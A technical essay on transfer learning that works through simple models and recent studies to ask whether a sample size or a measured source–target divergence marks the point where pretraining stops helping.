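There is no single target sample size at which pretraining stops helping. As the target dataset grows, a model trained from scratch catches up with the pretrained one at a rate that depends on label noise, the number of parameters and the distance between source and target. A small calculation shows how these factors combine, and that pretraining may help at every sample size if the pretrained model is well tuned.

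### A crossover in a simple model

Suppose a model has to estimate 100 numbers, and each target example gives one noisy reading of all of them, with a noise variance of 1. Averaging n examples leaves a squared error of 1/n per number, so the total error from scratch is

V = (noise variance × number of parameters) / n

or 100/n. The alternative is to use the source model unchanged. With enough source data it has no noise, but it has learned the source's numbers, which lie at a squared distance of B = 0.5 from the target's. More target data doesn't change B. The two errors are equal when

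n = (noise variance × number of parameters) / B

which is 200. With fewer examples the source model is better, and with more the from-scratch model is. Halving B would move the crossing to 400, and ten times as many parameters would move it to 2,000. (In linear regression the examples also have to separate the effects of the inputs. With 100 independent Gaussian inputs, the from-scratch error is 100/(n − 101) and the crossing is at 301.)

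Nobody has to choose between the two models, though. Fine-tuning starts at the source weights and moves part of the way towards what the target data suggest. A weighted average imitates this, with weight a on the source's numbers and 1 − a on the target averages. Its error is

a²B + (1 − a)²V

The best weight is a = V/(B + V), which gives an error of BV/(B + V). This is always lower than both B and V.

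| Target examples | From scratch | Source unchanged | Best mixture | Best weight on the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 80% |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.045 | 9% |

To match the best mixture, the from-scratch model always needs exactly 200 more examples than the mixture uses. The crossover number is therefore also what the source model is worth in target examples. The sample-efficiency gain falls from 5 with 50 examples to 2 with 200 and 1.1 with 2,000, but it never reaches 1. (The falling gains in the airflow study look similar, although there pretraining was worth somewhat more extra examples at the larger sizes.)

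A threshold does appear if the weight is wrong. The best weight for 50 examples is 80%, but a model that keeps this weight as the data grow will do worse than one trained from scratch once there are more than 300 examples. With a fixed weight of 50%, this happens above 600. Freezing most of a network has a similar effect, because the frozen layers stay at their source values however much target data there is. The thresholds found in experiments therefore partly reflect imperfect tuning.

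The best weight depends on B, which is unknown in practice but can be estimated from the target data. The James–Stein estimator (1961) sets the weight using the distance between the target averages and the source's numbers. If the noise variance is known and there are at least three numbers to estimate, its expected error is below V for every B and every n. In this example, its expected error is also at most 2/n above that of the best mixture, but fine-tuned networks have neither guarantee.

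Even with ideal tuning, the advantage of pretraining can become too small to matter. It equals V²/(B + V), which drops below 0.01 at about 1,320 examples and below 0.001 at about 4,370. Any reported stopping point therefore depends on a choice, perhaps implicit, of the smallest advantage that matters.

### A fairer control

The from-scratch model above uses the plain average of the target readings. In practice, developers also regularise models they train from scratch, which pulls the weights towards zero. With the best amount of regularisation, the error is SV/(S + V), where S is the squared distance from zero to the target's numbers. This has the same form as the error of the best mixture, with S in place of B, so which model has the lower error doesn't depend on n. Starting from the source is better whenever B is smaller than S, meaning that the source is nearer to the target than zero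 is.

If S is 1 and B is 0.5, the source's error is lower than the control's, at 0.4 versus 0.67 with 50 examples and 0.045 versus 0.048 with 2,000. If B is 2, the source's error is higher than the control's at every sample size. With 50 examples it is 1 versus 0.67, though the plain average's error is 2. The same pretrained model can therefore look harmful at every sample size when compared with this control, but helpful throughout when compared with the plain average.

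Hedges (2025), in *Source-Optimal Training is Transfer-Suboptimal*, proves a version of this for linear regression with more parameters than target examples. Two models train on the same target data with the same penalty, one on the distance from the source weights and the other on the distance from zero. The inputs are isotropic, meaning uncorrelated and equally variable in every direction. As the penalties shrink to nothing, the pretrained model does better exactly when

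‖w_T − w_S‖² + σ_S² p / (p − n_S − 1) < ‖w_T‖²

Here w_S and w_T are the true source and target weights, p is the number of parameters, n_S is the number of source examples and σ_S² is the noise variance in the source. For transfer to help, w_S must again be closer to w_T than zero is, by enough to offset the noise in the source estimate. This condition does not depend on the number of target examples, so, as Hedges puts it, transfer that helps with 10 target samples also helps with 10,000.

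This is because n target examples determine the weights in only n of the p directions. In the rest, each model keeps its starting weights, so a fraction (p − n)/p of its starting error remains. Suppose there are 1,000 parameters, and the squared distance to the target is 0.5 from the source model and 1 from zero. With 100 target examples, the remaining errors are 0.45 and 0.9. With 900, they are 0.05 and 0.1. Noise in the target labels adds the same amount to both models' errors. The benefit of pretraining therefore falls from 0.45 to 0.05 but stays positive.

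Source data can matter more than target data here. With 1,000 parameters and a source noise variance of 0.1, the allowance for noise is 0.2 with 500 source examples but about 1.0 with 900, enough to make transfer harmful in this example. A model without regularisation is most distorted by noise when it has almost as many examples as parameters. A penalty during source training avoids this, and Hedges finds that the best penalty for transfer is usually stronger than the best one for the source task.

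The independence from n fails when some directions vary more than others, because target data correct the high-variance directions first. Suppose a model has two inputs, with variances of 1 and 0.01. Before fine-tuning, the source model's coefficient is exactly right for the first input, but its coefficient for the second adds 1.0 to the error. Starting from zero instead adds 1.0 for the first input and 0.5 for the second. With a penalty of 100 and ten target examples, the error is about 1.00 starting from the source and 1.33 starting from zero. With 1,000 examples, the error from the first input is nearly gone in both models, but most of the error from the second remains. The total is then about 0.83 starting from the source and 0.42 starting from zero, so pretraining has become harmful.

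It also fails if developers tune one of the two models better than the other. The proof covers linear models, whose features are fixed, but a network trained from scratch can learn better features as its data grow. Hedges also reports experiments on image and text networks, but each used a single target sample size, so they don't test whether the independence carries over to networks.

### How the best possible rates depend on sample size

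The simple model assumes that the source data are unlimited. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, work out what finite amounts of both kinds of data can achieve in the worst case. They mostly assume that the same classifier is best for source and target, which is close to covariate shift. The value of source data then depends on the transfer exponent, the smallest ρ for which

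(target excess error)^ρ ≤ constant × (source excess error)

holds for every classifier under consideration. Excess error is the error beyond that of the best classifier.

For example, suppose a classifier labels everything above a cut-off as positive, and the labels contain no noise. Target inputs are spread evenly around the correct cut-off. Source inputs become rarer towards it, with a density that falls to zero in proportion to the distance. Setting the cut-off too high by t then causes an error proportional to t in the target but only to t² in the source, so ρ = 2. Ignoring constants, a million source examples locate the cut-off about as well as 1,000 target examples. With ρ = 3 they would be worth only 100. (An exponent of 2 gives the same N² as the worst case of Wu and colleagues.)

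The exponent can also be below 1. If source inputs cluster around the cut-off, or if source labels are cleaner, each source example can be more useful than a target example. Hanneke and Kpotufe call this super-transfer. Transfer can be easier in one direction than in the other, which a symmetric measure of distance between the two distributions can't capture.

If the source's best classifier is not the best one for the target, its excess error on the target, B, sets a floor that more source data cannot lower. Ignoring constants and logarithms, target data alone get below this floor once

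n > d / B^(2 − β)

where d measures how flexible the classifier is and β, between 0 and 1, measures how benign the label noise is. For a linear classifier with 100 weights, d is 100. If B is 5 percentage points, the crossing is at about 2,000 examples with the most benign noise and about 40,000 with the least. The noise alone can therefore change the threshold by a factor of 20.

In this theory, no method can beat using the better of the two datasets alone by more than a constant factor. The simple model is consistent with this, since its best mixture always has at least half the error of the better option, and exactly half at the crossover. But it is hard to tell which dataset is better from a small held-out set. With 50 held-out examples and an accuracy of about 80%, the standard error is almost 6 points, which could hide the difference between the two models.

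*Help Me Help You* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2024) shows that using source and target data together can sometimes achieve much more than using either alone. Suppose that an animal's shape and the background of the photograph both predict its species perfectly in the source, so the source data cannot show which to rely on. If the background predicts the wrong species in a quarter of target photographs, 20 target examples have a more than 99% chance of including at least one such error. The model can then learn the details of shape from the source data. Because a few target examples make a large source dataset usable here, the sum of the two sample sizes would be a very poor measure of their combined value.

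Problems with a convex loss and a convex set of models, such as linear regression, never belong to this favourable category. This result concerns worst cases, so particular linear problems can still benefit a lot when source and target data cover different directions, as in Wu and colleagues' example. Hanneke and Kpotufe also find that methods like fine-tuning achieve the best possible rate for convex problems if source and target share a best predictor, but that they can otherwise lead to negative transfer.

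### Sharp thresholds from copied weights

Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *Phase Transitions in Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Perceptrons*, find an exact threshold in a model with a single layer. They copy a random fraction of the source weights, freeze them and fit the rest to target data. Similarity is the cosine c of the angle between the true source and target weights, so 1 means they point in the same direction. For squared loss without regularisation, and outcomes that follow a ReLU function, copying helps only if

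c > 1 − ½ [1/(n_T/p − 1) − 1/(n_S/p − 1)]

for n_T target examples, n_S source examples and p weights, with more examples than weights in both datasets. This is the earlier comparison of B with V, except that the source weights now contain noise too.

With 1,000 weights and 20,000 source examples, the required similarity is 0.53 for 2,000 target examples, 0.90 for 5,000 and 0.97 for 10,000. Beyond 20,000 target examples, no similarity is high enough, because even a source with identical true weights would give a noisier estimate than the target data. At the required similarity, the best choice switches directly from copying no weights to copying all.

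Dhifallah and Lu call this a phase transition, but it depends on each weight being either copied fully or not at all. They also test a softer method that penalises distance from the source weights. In a regression simulation with a similarity of 0.75 and 12 times as much source as target data, this method gave the lowest error at every target sample size, while copying half the weights helped only at small sizes. Training without transfer did best when the similarity was very low, but the strength of the penalty was fixed in advance, and a weaker penalty should have reduced the harm.

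### Experiments with a from-scratch control

Four studies compare pretraining with training from scratch, using target datasets of different sizes. *The Role of Pre-training Data in Transfer Learning* (Entezari, Wortsman and colleagues, early 2020s) fine-tunes image classifiers from several sources. *Data-centric strategies enable cross-center generalization of convolutional neural networks* (Sun, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adapts a network that outlines the brain in CT scans. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues, 2026) predicts sepsis in intensive care six hours ahead. *SurvivEHR* (Gadd, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) pretrains a model on the primary care records of 23 million patients in the UK.

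| Study | Target data | What differed from the source | Pretrained compared with from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entezari and colleagues | Nine image datasets, from a few examples per class to all of them | New classes and often new kinds of image | With all the data, 79.5% average accuracy for the worst source and 65.7% from scratch |
| Sun and colleagues | 5 to 75 scans per hospital | Mainly the thickness of the CT slices | 0.978 and 0.910 with 5 scans, 0.980 and 0.973 with 75 (overlap with the correct outline, where 1 is perfect) |
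| Tranchellini and colleagues | About 1,200 to 100,000 hospital stays | Hospital, patients and measurements | One type of network usually did better with pretraining at all sizes, while the results for others were mixed |
| Gadd and colleagues | Up to 572,096 patients | New outcomes for some of the same population | With all the data, 0.824 and 0.816 for hypertension, 0.691 and 0.648 for cardiovascular disease (concordance, where guessing gives 0.5) |

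In the image study by Entezari and colleagues, the choice of pretraining source mattered a lot when there were only a few target examples per class. With all the target data, the best and worst sources were only about three points apart on average, but pretraining still did much better than training from scratch. On CIFAR-100, with 50,000 target images, the worst source gave 81.6% accuracy, compared with 72.8% from scratch. So pretraining can still help at a sample size where the choice of source matters little. They chose the training settings by test accuracy, which makes the scores somewhat optimistic.

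### Five brain scans against 75

In the CT study, a pretrained network fine-tuned on five scans outperformed one trained from scratch on 75, with overlap scores of 0.978 versus 0.973 on 520 test scans. The sample-efficiency gain was therefore more than 15-fold. The choice of scans hardly mattered, since ten sets of five all gave scores of at least 0.976. Results were similar at a second hospital.

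The task is unusually favourable to pretraining. The source model already outlined brains and scored 0.963 without adaptation. It was trained on scans with 5 mm slices and did worse on scans with slices of 1 mm or less. This is close to covariate shift, because the correct outline of a brain doesn't depend on slice thickness. Each labelled scan also provides far more information than a single label would, because radiologists mark every point as brain or not brain.

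Sun and colleagues decided in advance that a difference of less than 0.01 would be too small to matter. By that standard, the lead of five scans over 75 doesn't matter, and neither does pretraining's advantage of about 0.007 at 75 scans. Pretraining therefore stopped making a meaningful difference somewhere between 5 and 75 scans, although the pretrained network was still ahead at 75. The control may also have been weaker than necessary, because it used the same training procedure as the pretrained network, including a low learning rate chosen for fine-tuning, and networks that start from random weights often need a higher one.

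### Advice by sample size for sepsis

The sepsis study gives explicit advice by target size. It recommends full fine-tuning for up to 8,000 hospital stays. For 8,000 to 32,000, it recommends training on source and target data together while making their features look alike. Above 32,000, it suggests pooling the two datasets or training on the target alone. (Tranchellini and colleagues call full fine-tuning "retraining" and use "fine-tuning" for updating only the last layers, which did consistently worse.)

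Tranchellini and colleagues chose these boundaries before comparing the methods and describe them as "pragmatic, not universal", so they are not estimates of where one method overtakes another. The hospitals also differ between size groups. The Swiss database has only about 24,000 stays for training, so the largest group contains only American targets. For convolutional networks, the best model type overall, full fine-tuning still ranked first above 32,000 stays.

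Their results also show how much the crossover can vary within one task. For the Swiss target, a convolutional network pretrained on the American database eICU had an AUROC of 0.689 without adaptation. Training from scratch overtook it between 4,800 and 12,000 stays. When the source was MIMIC-IV, another American database, the crossover came at around 2,400 stays. For a recurrent network pretrained on eICU, it came before 1,200. All these comparisons use the same target patients, and only 170 of those in the test set developed sepsis, so the exact crossover points are uncertain.

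The number of stays is also a poor measure of the available information, because the smallest Swiss sample had about 1,200 stays but only about 76 with sepsis. Tranchellini and colleagues found significant differences between databases in 37% to 60% of the clinical variables, depending on the pair. They did not test whether the relation between those variables and sepsis had changed, so the cut-offs can't be attributed to covariate shift alone. The pretrained networks also had stronger regularisation than the networks trained from scratch, which may account for part of their advantage.

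### Small cohorts in primary care

Gadd and colleagues report substantial benefits from pretraining when fewer than 100,000 patients were available for fine-tuning, and smaller but clear ones with all 572,096. A hospital would consider 100,000 patients a large dataset. The number is this high partly because some outcomes are rare over five years and a transformer needs a lot of data to learn from whole medical histories.

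In the regional results, the measured benefit of pretraining again depends heavily on the control. For hypertension in the North East of England, pretraining raised the transformer's concordance by 0.30, from 0.524 to 0.825. But the transformer trained from scratch had learned almost nothing, and the gain was only 0.05 over a penalised Cox model, a standard statistical method that reached 0.776 without pretraining. For cardiovascular disease in the same region, the Cox model did better than the pretrained transformer (0.666 against 0.637). When models trained in the North East were used to predict cardiovascular disease in London, pretraining lowered the concordance slightly, from 0.643 to 0.635.

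This study provides little evidence about how a shift in the inputs changes the threshold, because the pretraining data came from the same national database as the target patients. The main change was the task, from predicting the next event in a patient's record during pretraining to predicting particular diseases over five years during fine-tuning.

### Results that don't fit the simple model

Training from scratch sometimes fails for reasons other than noise. On one task in *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026), a fine-tuned model reached 77.7% accuracy after 5,000 training steps, while the same model trained from scratch stayed at 0%. The formula for V assumes that training finds the best fit to the data, which training from scratch apparently did not do here. Longer training might have worked, but a crossover calculated from noise and parameter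 counts would be meaningless for such a task.

Extra source data can help more when target data are plentiful, although the simple model predicts that a better source matters most when they are scarce. *Pre-Training for Simulation-Based Science* (2026) varied the pretraining set from 100,000 to 100 million simulated particle jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. With 10,000 jets for fine-tuning, most versions of the network showed essentially no improvement as the pretraining set grew. With the full fine-tuning set, all of them improved substantially. Perhaps the larger pretraining sets taught the network finer features that it could use only after seeing many target examples. The comparison covers one small network, so larger ones might behave differently.

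The best way to fine-tune can also change with sample size, so thresholds found with a single method are hard to interpret. *Benchmarking Foundation Models and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Prognosis Prediction in Medical Imaging* (2025) compared methods on chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients, using datasets of 99 to 13,639 images. Full fine-tuning of convolutional networks performed best on small datasets with classes of unequal size. Methods that update few weights, such as LoRA, were competitive on larger datasets. With only a few images per class, linear probing of the large pretrained models was the most stable. Every model was pretrained, so the study did not test whether pretraining helps.

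There is less evidence of a minimum size below which fine-tuning is worse than using the source model unchanged. In the simple model, the best mixture has a lower error than the source for any number of target examples. *LLM-Inspired Pretrain-Then-Finetune for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization* (2026) tested fine-tuning sets of 10 to 700 examples with sources at four distances from the target. Fine-tuning reduced error at all four distances, and the reduction grew with the number of examples. For the brain scans, five examples were enough for fine-tuning to help. Fine-tuning on so few examples can still make a model worse if the sample is unrepresentative or the training settings allow the weights to move too far.

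## Can a measured divergence, or a diagnosis of the shift, predict whether fine-tuning will work?

No single sample size marks the point where pretraining stops helping, so practitioners might hope to find a divergence between source and target beyond which they should train from scratch. The best-known theory linking divergence to error comes from Shai Ben-David and colleagues, who published bounds on the target error in 2006 and 2010.

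### What an error bound contains

Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, of their course on transfer learning, give the simplest of these bounds, which applies to a source model used unchanged on the target:

target error ≤ source error + input divergence + labelling disagreement

The input divergence here is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that source and target assign to the same set of inputs. It ranges from 0 to 1. The labelling disagreement is the average difference between the correct source and target labels over source inputs.

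The proof goes from source to target in two steps. Giving the source inputs their target labels raises the error by at most the share of labels that change. Replacing the source inputs with target inputs then changes the share of inputs the model gets wrong by at most the total variation distance.

Feng and Tian assume that each input has one definite label. The same argument works for uncertain labels if the disagreement is defined as the average change in the probability of illness, so the bound also covers the disease test. In that example, the source model classifies everyone as healthy and is wrong for 10% of the source population. The table adds a second conditional shift, in which a health authority narrows its definition of the illness until only 1% of people with a positive test count as ill. The KL divergence compares the joint distributions of test result and illness.

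| Target | KL divergence | Input divergence | Labelling disagreement | Bound on error | Actual error | Avoidable errors (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist clinic (covariate shift) | 0.10 | 21.0% | 0% | 31.0% | 16.7% | 0 |
| Wider definition (conditional shift) | 0.10 | 0% | 11.3% | 21.3% | 21.3% | 13.5 |
| Narrower definition (conditional shift) | 0.10 | 0% | 8.7% | 18.7% | 1.3% | 0 |
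| Outbreak (label shift) | 0.31 | 21.0% | 15.9% | 46.9% | 40.0% | 24.0 |

The clinic and the wider definition have almost the same KL divergence from the source, but classifying everyone as healthy is still the best rule at the clinic. Under the wider definition, that rule is wrong for the 27% of people who test positive and adds 13.5 points of error. The bound also puts the two cases in the wrong order, with a higher limit for the clinic.

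Knowing both the type and size of the shift would not be enough either. The narrower definition is also a conditional shift with a KL divergence of about 0.10, but it causes no avoidable errors, because the chance of illness after a positive test was already below 50% and falls further. The model still predicts a 33% chance when the true chance is 1%. The outbreak has the largest divergence and the most avoidable errors, yet adding one constant to the model's logit corrects them all.

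### Why the bound gives no cut-off

Differences irrelevant to the task can make the input divergence large. If every target photograph has a timestamp in the corner and no source photograph does, the total variation distance is 1. The bound then allows an error of 100%, even if the model ignores the timestamp.

A tighter version of the bound uses only inputs on which two candidate classifiers disagree. With very simple classifiers, this can exclude the timestamp. But deep networks could learn to detect it, so for them the divergence may still be 1. Feng and Tian also point out that this version is looser than the first when there is no shift. If source and target are identical and the best classifier has an error of 16%, this version guarantees only an error of at most 48%, even with unlimited source data.

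Unlabelled data is enough to estimate the input divergence, but the disagreement term requires target labels. A practitioner with enough target labels could measure the target error directly.

Feng and Tian do derive a rule that resembles a cut-off. It adds the input divergence to the combined source and target error of the best shared classifier and compares the sum with a constant times

√(V/n)

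where n is the number of target examples and V measures how flexible the classifiers are. If the sum is smaller, the rule is to train on the pooled source and target data, and otherwise on the target alone. For a linear classifier with 100 features, V is 101. With 50 target examples the square root is 1.42, while the divergence can never exceed 1, so the rule would recommend pooling for almost any shift. With 10,000 examples it falls to 0.10, which could distinguish mild shifts from severe ones. However, the theory doesn't supply the constant, and the estimate of the sum has an error of about the same size as the threshold.

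### Does distance predict the result of fine-tuning?

A measure of distance could still be useful in practice if it predicted results well. (The weak link that Khorasani and colleagues found between KL divergence and accuracy is little evidence either way.)

In *LLM-Inspired Pretrain-Then-Finetune for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization*, a model estimates the average demand for each of many products from a single noisy observation. The distribution of average demand differs between source and target while the noise stays the same, so this is label shift with a numerical outcome. The researchers pretrained 15 models on simulated products, each with a different distribution of average demand, and measured how far each was from the target distribution.

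Before fine-tuning, the error grew with distance from the source. After fine-tuning on 500 target observations, all 15 models had low error, much lower than a model trained from scratch, and distance hardly predicted their error. The paper's theory suggests why. Apart from the limits of the network, its bound on the error is the smaller of two terms, one that depends on distance and one that shrinks as the fine-tuning set grows. Once the second is smaller, distance no longer affects the bound.

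In one experiment, fine-tuning brought little or no improvement below a distance of about 2, but in another experiment in the same paper, it improved a model whose source was at a distance of 1.41. The measure is also crude, because it compares the three centres of the source distribution with those of the target (1, 3 and 4) in the order in which they are listed. A source with its centres listed as 4, 3 and 1 would have the same distribution as the target but a distance of 4.2. With two other target distributions, fine-tuning on the smallest samples did worse than leaving the pretrained model unchanged, so a sample can be too small for fine-tuning to help.

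In *Understanding the Transfer Limits of Vision Foundation Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took two models, both pretrained on prostate scans, and fine-tuned them for five tasks, including finding lesions and sharpening images. For each task, they compared the network's features before and after fine-tuning using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is zero when two sets of features have the same distribution. The smaller the MMD, the more the fine-tuned model outperformed a specialised model built for the task, with a correlation stronger than −0.8.

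How far a model's features moved on each task depended on how it had been pretrained. One model had been pretrained to fill in hidden parts of scans, and its features moved least when it was fine-tuned to correct distorted images (0.006) and most when it was fine-tuned to grade suspected cancer (0.80). The other had been pretrained to tell image regions apart, with the help of labelled lesions, and its features moved least for outlining lesions (0.005) and most for correcting distortion (0.78). It makes sense that the benefit of pretraining depends on how well the pretraining task matches the target task.

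This measure is of little use as a forecast, though, because it is available only after fine-tuning, when it is easier to check the model's accuracy on held-out cases. The correlation is also based on only five tasks per model, and with five points even a correlation of −0.9 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.99 to −0.09. Some details in the text are inconsistent. It reports the same gains for both models on two tasks where the trend requires them to differ, and it describes the first model's encoder as frozen, in which case its features should not have changed.

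Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, tested whether the KL divergence between two hospitals' patients predicts how well calibrated a model trained at one hospital is at the other. They studied patients at six hospitals who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver, and the models predicted the risk of recurrence within five years. The larger the divergence, measured on risk factors and outcomes together, the worse the calibration. The rank correlation was 0.61 for patients who had surgery alone and 0.74 for those who also had chemotherapy.

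A much simpler measure, the difference between two hospitals' average five-year recurrence-free survival, did at least as well. Its correlation with calibration error was 0.80 in the first group and 0.74 in the second. One likely reason is that the KL divergence is hard to estimate with about eight variables and only 70 patients in the smallest group. For surgery alone, choosing the model from the hospital with the most similar survival always gave the lowest or second-lowest calibration error.

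A large difference in outcomes need not rule a model out, which makes this result less surprising. At Johns Hopkins, 22% of patients who had surgery alone were free of recurrence after five years, compared with 62% in Graz. A model that reproduces the Johns Hopkins figure will usually predict far too much recurrence in Graz, and the average calibration error there was close to 35 percentage points. A constant fitted to a few dozen local patients should remove much of this error.

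Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a model is useful, either. The Graz model was well calibrated for surgery-alone patients at the Cleveland Clinic, but it gave nearly all of them a risk between 20% and 45%. Using it to decide who should have chemotherapy was hardly better than treating everyone. Bertsimas and colleagues used conventional survival models without fine-tuning. Their 20 pairs of hospitals in each group come from only five hospitals, so the correlations are less certain than they would be with 20 independent pairs.

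### What unlabelled inputs can rule out

The type of a shift may be a better guide than its size, because the type suggests what to correct. Identifying the type without target labels requires an assumption. For example, the outbreak and the specialist clinic produce identical test results, so data from undiagnosed patients could not distinguish them, however many patients were tested.

Richer inputs can sometimes rule out label shift. Under label shift, the target inputs must be a mixture of the source classes in new proportions. Suppose a more detailed test gives a negative, weak or strong result, with these probabilities:

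| | Negative | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Healthy | 80% | 15% | 5% |

Unlabelled data can rule out label shift alone as the explanation for a change, but they can't confirm it. For example, if 40% of target patients test negative, label shift implies a prevalence of 57%, so 36% of patients should have a strong result. If only 10% do, label shift alone can't explain the change. Even if 36% do, covariate shift is still possible, because it allows any distribution of inputs.

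A few labels help far more. In the outbreak, 75% of people who test positive are ill, compared with 33% at the clinic. Suppose a doctor diagnoses ten people who test positive and concludes there is an outbreak if at least six are ill. This rule is right about 92% of the time in either place.

### Combining tests on outputs and features

*Automatic dataset shift identification to support root cause analysis* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for medical images that works without target labels. It distinguishes a change in prevalence, a change in the images, and both together. To compare new images with a reference set, it uses one test on the diagnostic model's predicted probabilities and another, based on MMD, on features from a separate network trained without labels.

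The two tests are sensitive to different changes. Comparing predictions worked best when prevalence changed, but it detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients, because these hardly affected the predictions. With 250 mammography exams, it detected 25% of changes in the mix of scanners, while tests on features from trained networks detected at least 80%. Even features from a network trained only on everyday photographs worked well.

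If either test finds a difference, the method estimates the new prevalence by assuming label shift. It then removes cases from the reference set until the set's prevalence matches that estimate, and compares the features again. If the difference disappears, the method attributes it to prevalence. If it remains, the images must have changed, and prevalence may have changed too. The method concludes that both have changed if matching the prevalence removes a difference in the predictions but not in the features.

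With 500 images, the method correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts, and with 1,000 it identified 95%. For changes of scanner or site, it averaged 89% with 500 images (or 250 mammography exams). When prevalence and images changed together, it was right 85% of the time with 1,000 images. Small samples were enough only for large shifts. The images need no labels, so several hundred may be easy to obtain, but the method also requires a reference set of 1,000 to 2,000 images or exams.

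These rates probably depend on the shifts that Roschewitz and colleagues chose to simulate. A different scanner or a different proportion of women changes the images in ways that usually don't resemble the disease. If a clinic selected patients because their X-rays looked like pneumonia, matching the prevalence might remove the difference in features, and the method would then wrongly report a change in prevalence. Removing cases also makes the reference set smaller, so the second comparison could miss a real difference. (The paper's formal definition of label shift keeps P(x) fixed, which would rule out most changes in prevalence, but the method doesn't rely on this.)

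The method cannot identify conditional shift. If two hospitals have the same images but label them differently, neither test can detect the difference, because neither uses the new hospital's labels.

### When annotators use different standards

Ralitsa Ianatchkova's student thesis, *A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning* (2026), separates the patient's true condition from the label an annotator assigns. Annotation shift is a change in the probability of each label given the true condition. For instance, one hospital might call a borderline case of arthritis "moderate" while another calls it "mild".

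Comparing the proportions of labels at the two hospitals can be misleading. If one hospital labels more patients as ill, it may have more ill patients or a lower threshold for labeling them as ill. The two differences can also cancel out, leaving the proportions the same.

The thesis proposes training one model at each hospital and testing both models at both hospitals. If hospital B has the lower threshold, a model trained at A will give too many low grades by B's standard, and a model trained at B will give too many high grades by A's. The measure for each model is the share of predictions that are too high minus the share that are too low. In simulations, different thresholds produced large values of opposite sign, between about −0.35 and 0.50, while similarly sized changes in prevalence had much weaker effects.

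A change in how the disease appears on the scans can produce the same pattern. The thesis concludes that annotation shift can't be identified from the observed data alone if removing such a change would also remove information about the disease. The pattern also appears mainly when one group of annotators is consistently stricter, not when the group is merely less reliable.

The simulations used 5,000 examples from each source. A separate target model trained on only 50 would be unreliable, so only the source model can be tested in both places. If it is wrong for 20% of 50 target cases, the difference between the share it grades too high and the share it grades too low has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a large difference in grading standards but not a subtle one. Having annotators from both hospitals grade the same few dozen images would be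 a more direct check.

An earlier case study illustrates how much the labelling method can matter. *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* (Vargas, Tsou and colleagues, 2023) compared tweets labelled as positive or negative by their emoticons with a small set labelled by hand. Plots of the features from five of six pretrained language models clearly separated the two sets. GPT-2 reached 84.1% accuracy on the hand-labelled tweets after full fine-tuning on 20,000 emoticon-labelled ones. A linear probe trained on 300 hand-labelled tweets reached 86.3%, although each test used only the remaining 59.

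The plots correctly showed that the two sets differed, but not why. The tweets came from different searches and had different kinds of labels, and either difference could explain the lower accuracy after fine-tuning. Vargas and colleagues describe their check as ad hoc and qualitative.

### Using visible shifts to estimate hidden ones

Even when a conditional shift can't be observed, the shift in the inputs may roughly indicate its size. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Beyond reweighting*, tested this on 680 social-science studies that repeated experiments on 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. For each pair of sites, they tried to predict the result at one site from the result at the other.

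Even after adjusting for differences in age, gender, education, income and political views, the 95% intervals contained the new result less than 95% of the time, and the adjustment didn't always bring the estimate closer to that result. The relation between these characteristics and the outcome must therefore have differed between sites.

However, this conditional shift was usually no larger than the covariate shift when both were measured in standard deviations. The covariate measure is the typical difference in the average of each characteristic. The conditional measure is the change in the average outcome after adjusting for those characteristics, relative to the variation they don't explain. If two sites' participants typically differ by 0.2 standard deviations in their characteristics, the conditional shift is probably below 0.2 as well. For a 95% range, the paper's rule of thumb would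 give about 0.29. Prediction intervals based on this relation were reliable and much shorter than those that allowed for the worst case.

This is compatible with the finding that changes in P(y|x) caused most of the large accuracy drops in the WhyShift benchmark, because Jin and colleagues compare the standardised sizes of the shifts, while WhyShift compares how much each contributes to the loss. A characteristic can change a lot between places without affecting accuracy much if the outcome hardly depends on it.

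Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which many small, accidental influences affect observed and unobserved characteristics alike. They limit their conclusions to settings like this, where researchers try to keep everything the same but small differences remain. Two hospitals that follow the same protocol might qualify, but a deliberate change would not. For example, the wider definition of the illness leaves the test results unchanged, so this rule would wrongly predict no conditional shift.

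### Choosing with a small validation set

A practitioner can prepare a model for each plausible type of shift and use a few target labels to choose among them, without diagnosing the shift first. Ha and Chen (2025), in *When few labeled target data suffice*, propose such a procedure for linear models. It builds several models from source data and, where useful, unlabelled target data, fine-tunes each on a small labelled target set, and keeps the one with the lowest error on a separate validation set.

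One starting model suits a hidden disturbance that affects the inputs in a few directions, another suits a change in how a few inputs influence the rest, and a third suits a change in how strongly the outcome affects some of the inputs. Each restricts fine-tuning in its own way, so the target labels only have to correct a small part of the model. If the shift involves r directions out of d inputs, the error due to having only n target labels is of order r/n instead of d/n. With 100 inputs and a shift in five directions, 100 target labels would make this error about as small as 2,000 would without the restriction.

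All three cases assume that the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. Ha and Chen point out that when the inputs cause the outcome, unlabelled target data contain no information about a change in P(y|x).

The procedure comes with a guarantee. If at least one candidate matches the actual shift, the excess error of the chosen model is at most that candidate's error bound plus a term of order

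√(log(M/δ) / n_val)

where M is the number of source datasets, n_val is the number of validation cases, and δ sets how likely the guarantee is to fail. There are 2M + 1 candidates. At the same overall confidence of 95%, going from 4 source datasets to 40, or from 9 candidates to 81, raises this term by about a third (ignoring constants). Halving the validation set raises it by 41%. Extra candidates are therefore fairly cheap, but if none of them matches the shift, the guarantee doesn't apply.

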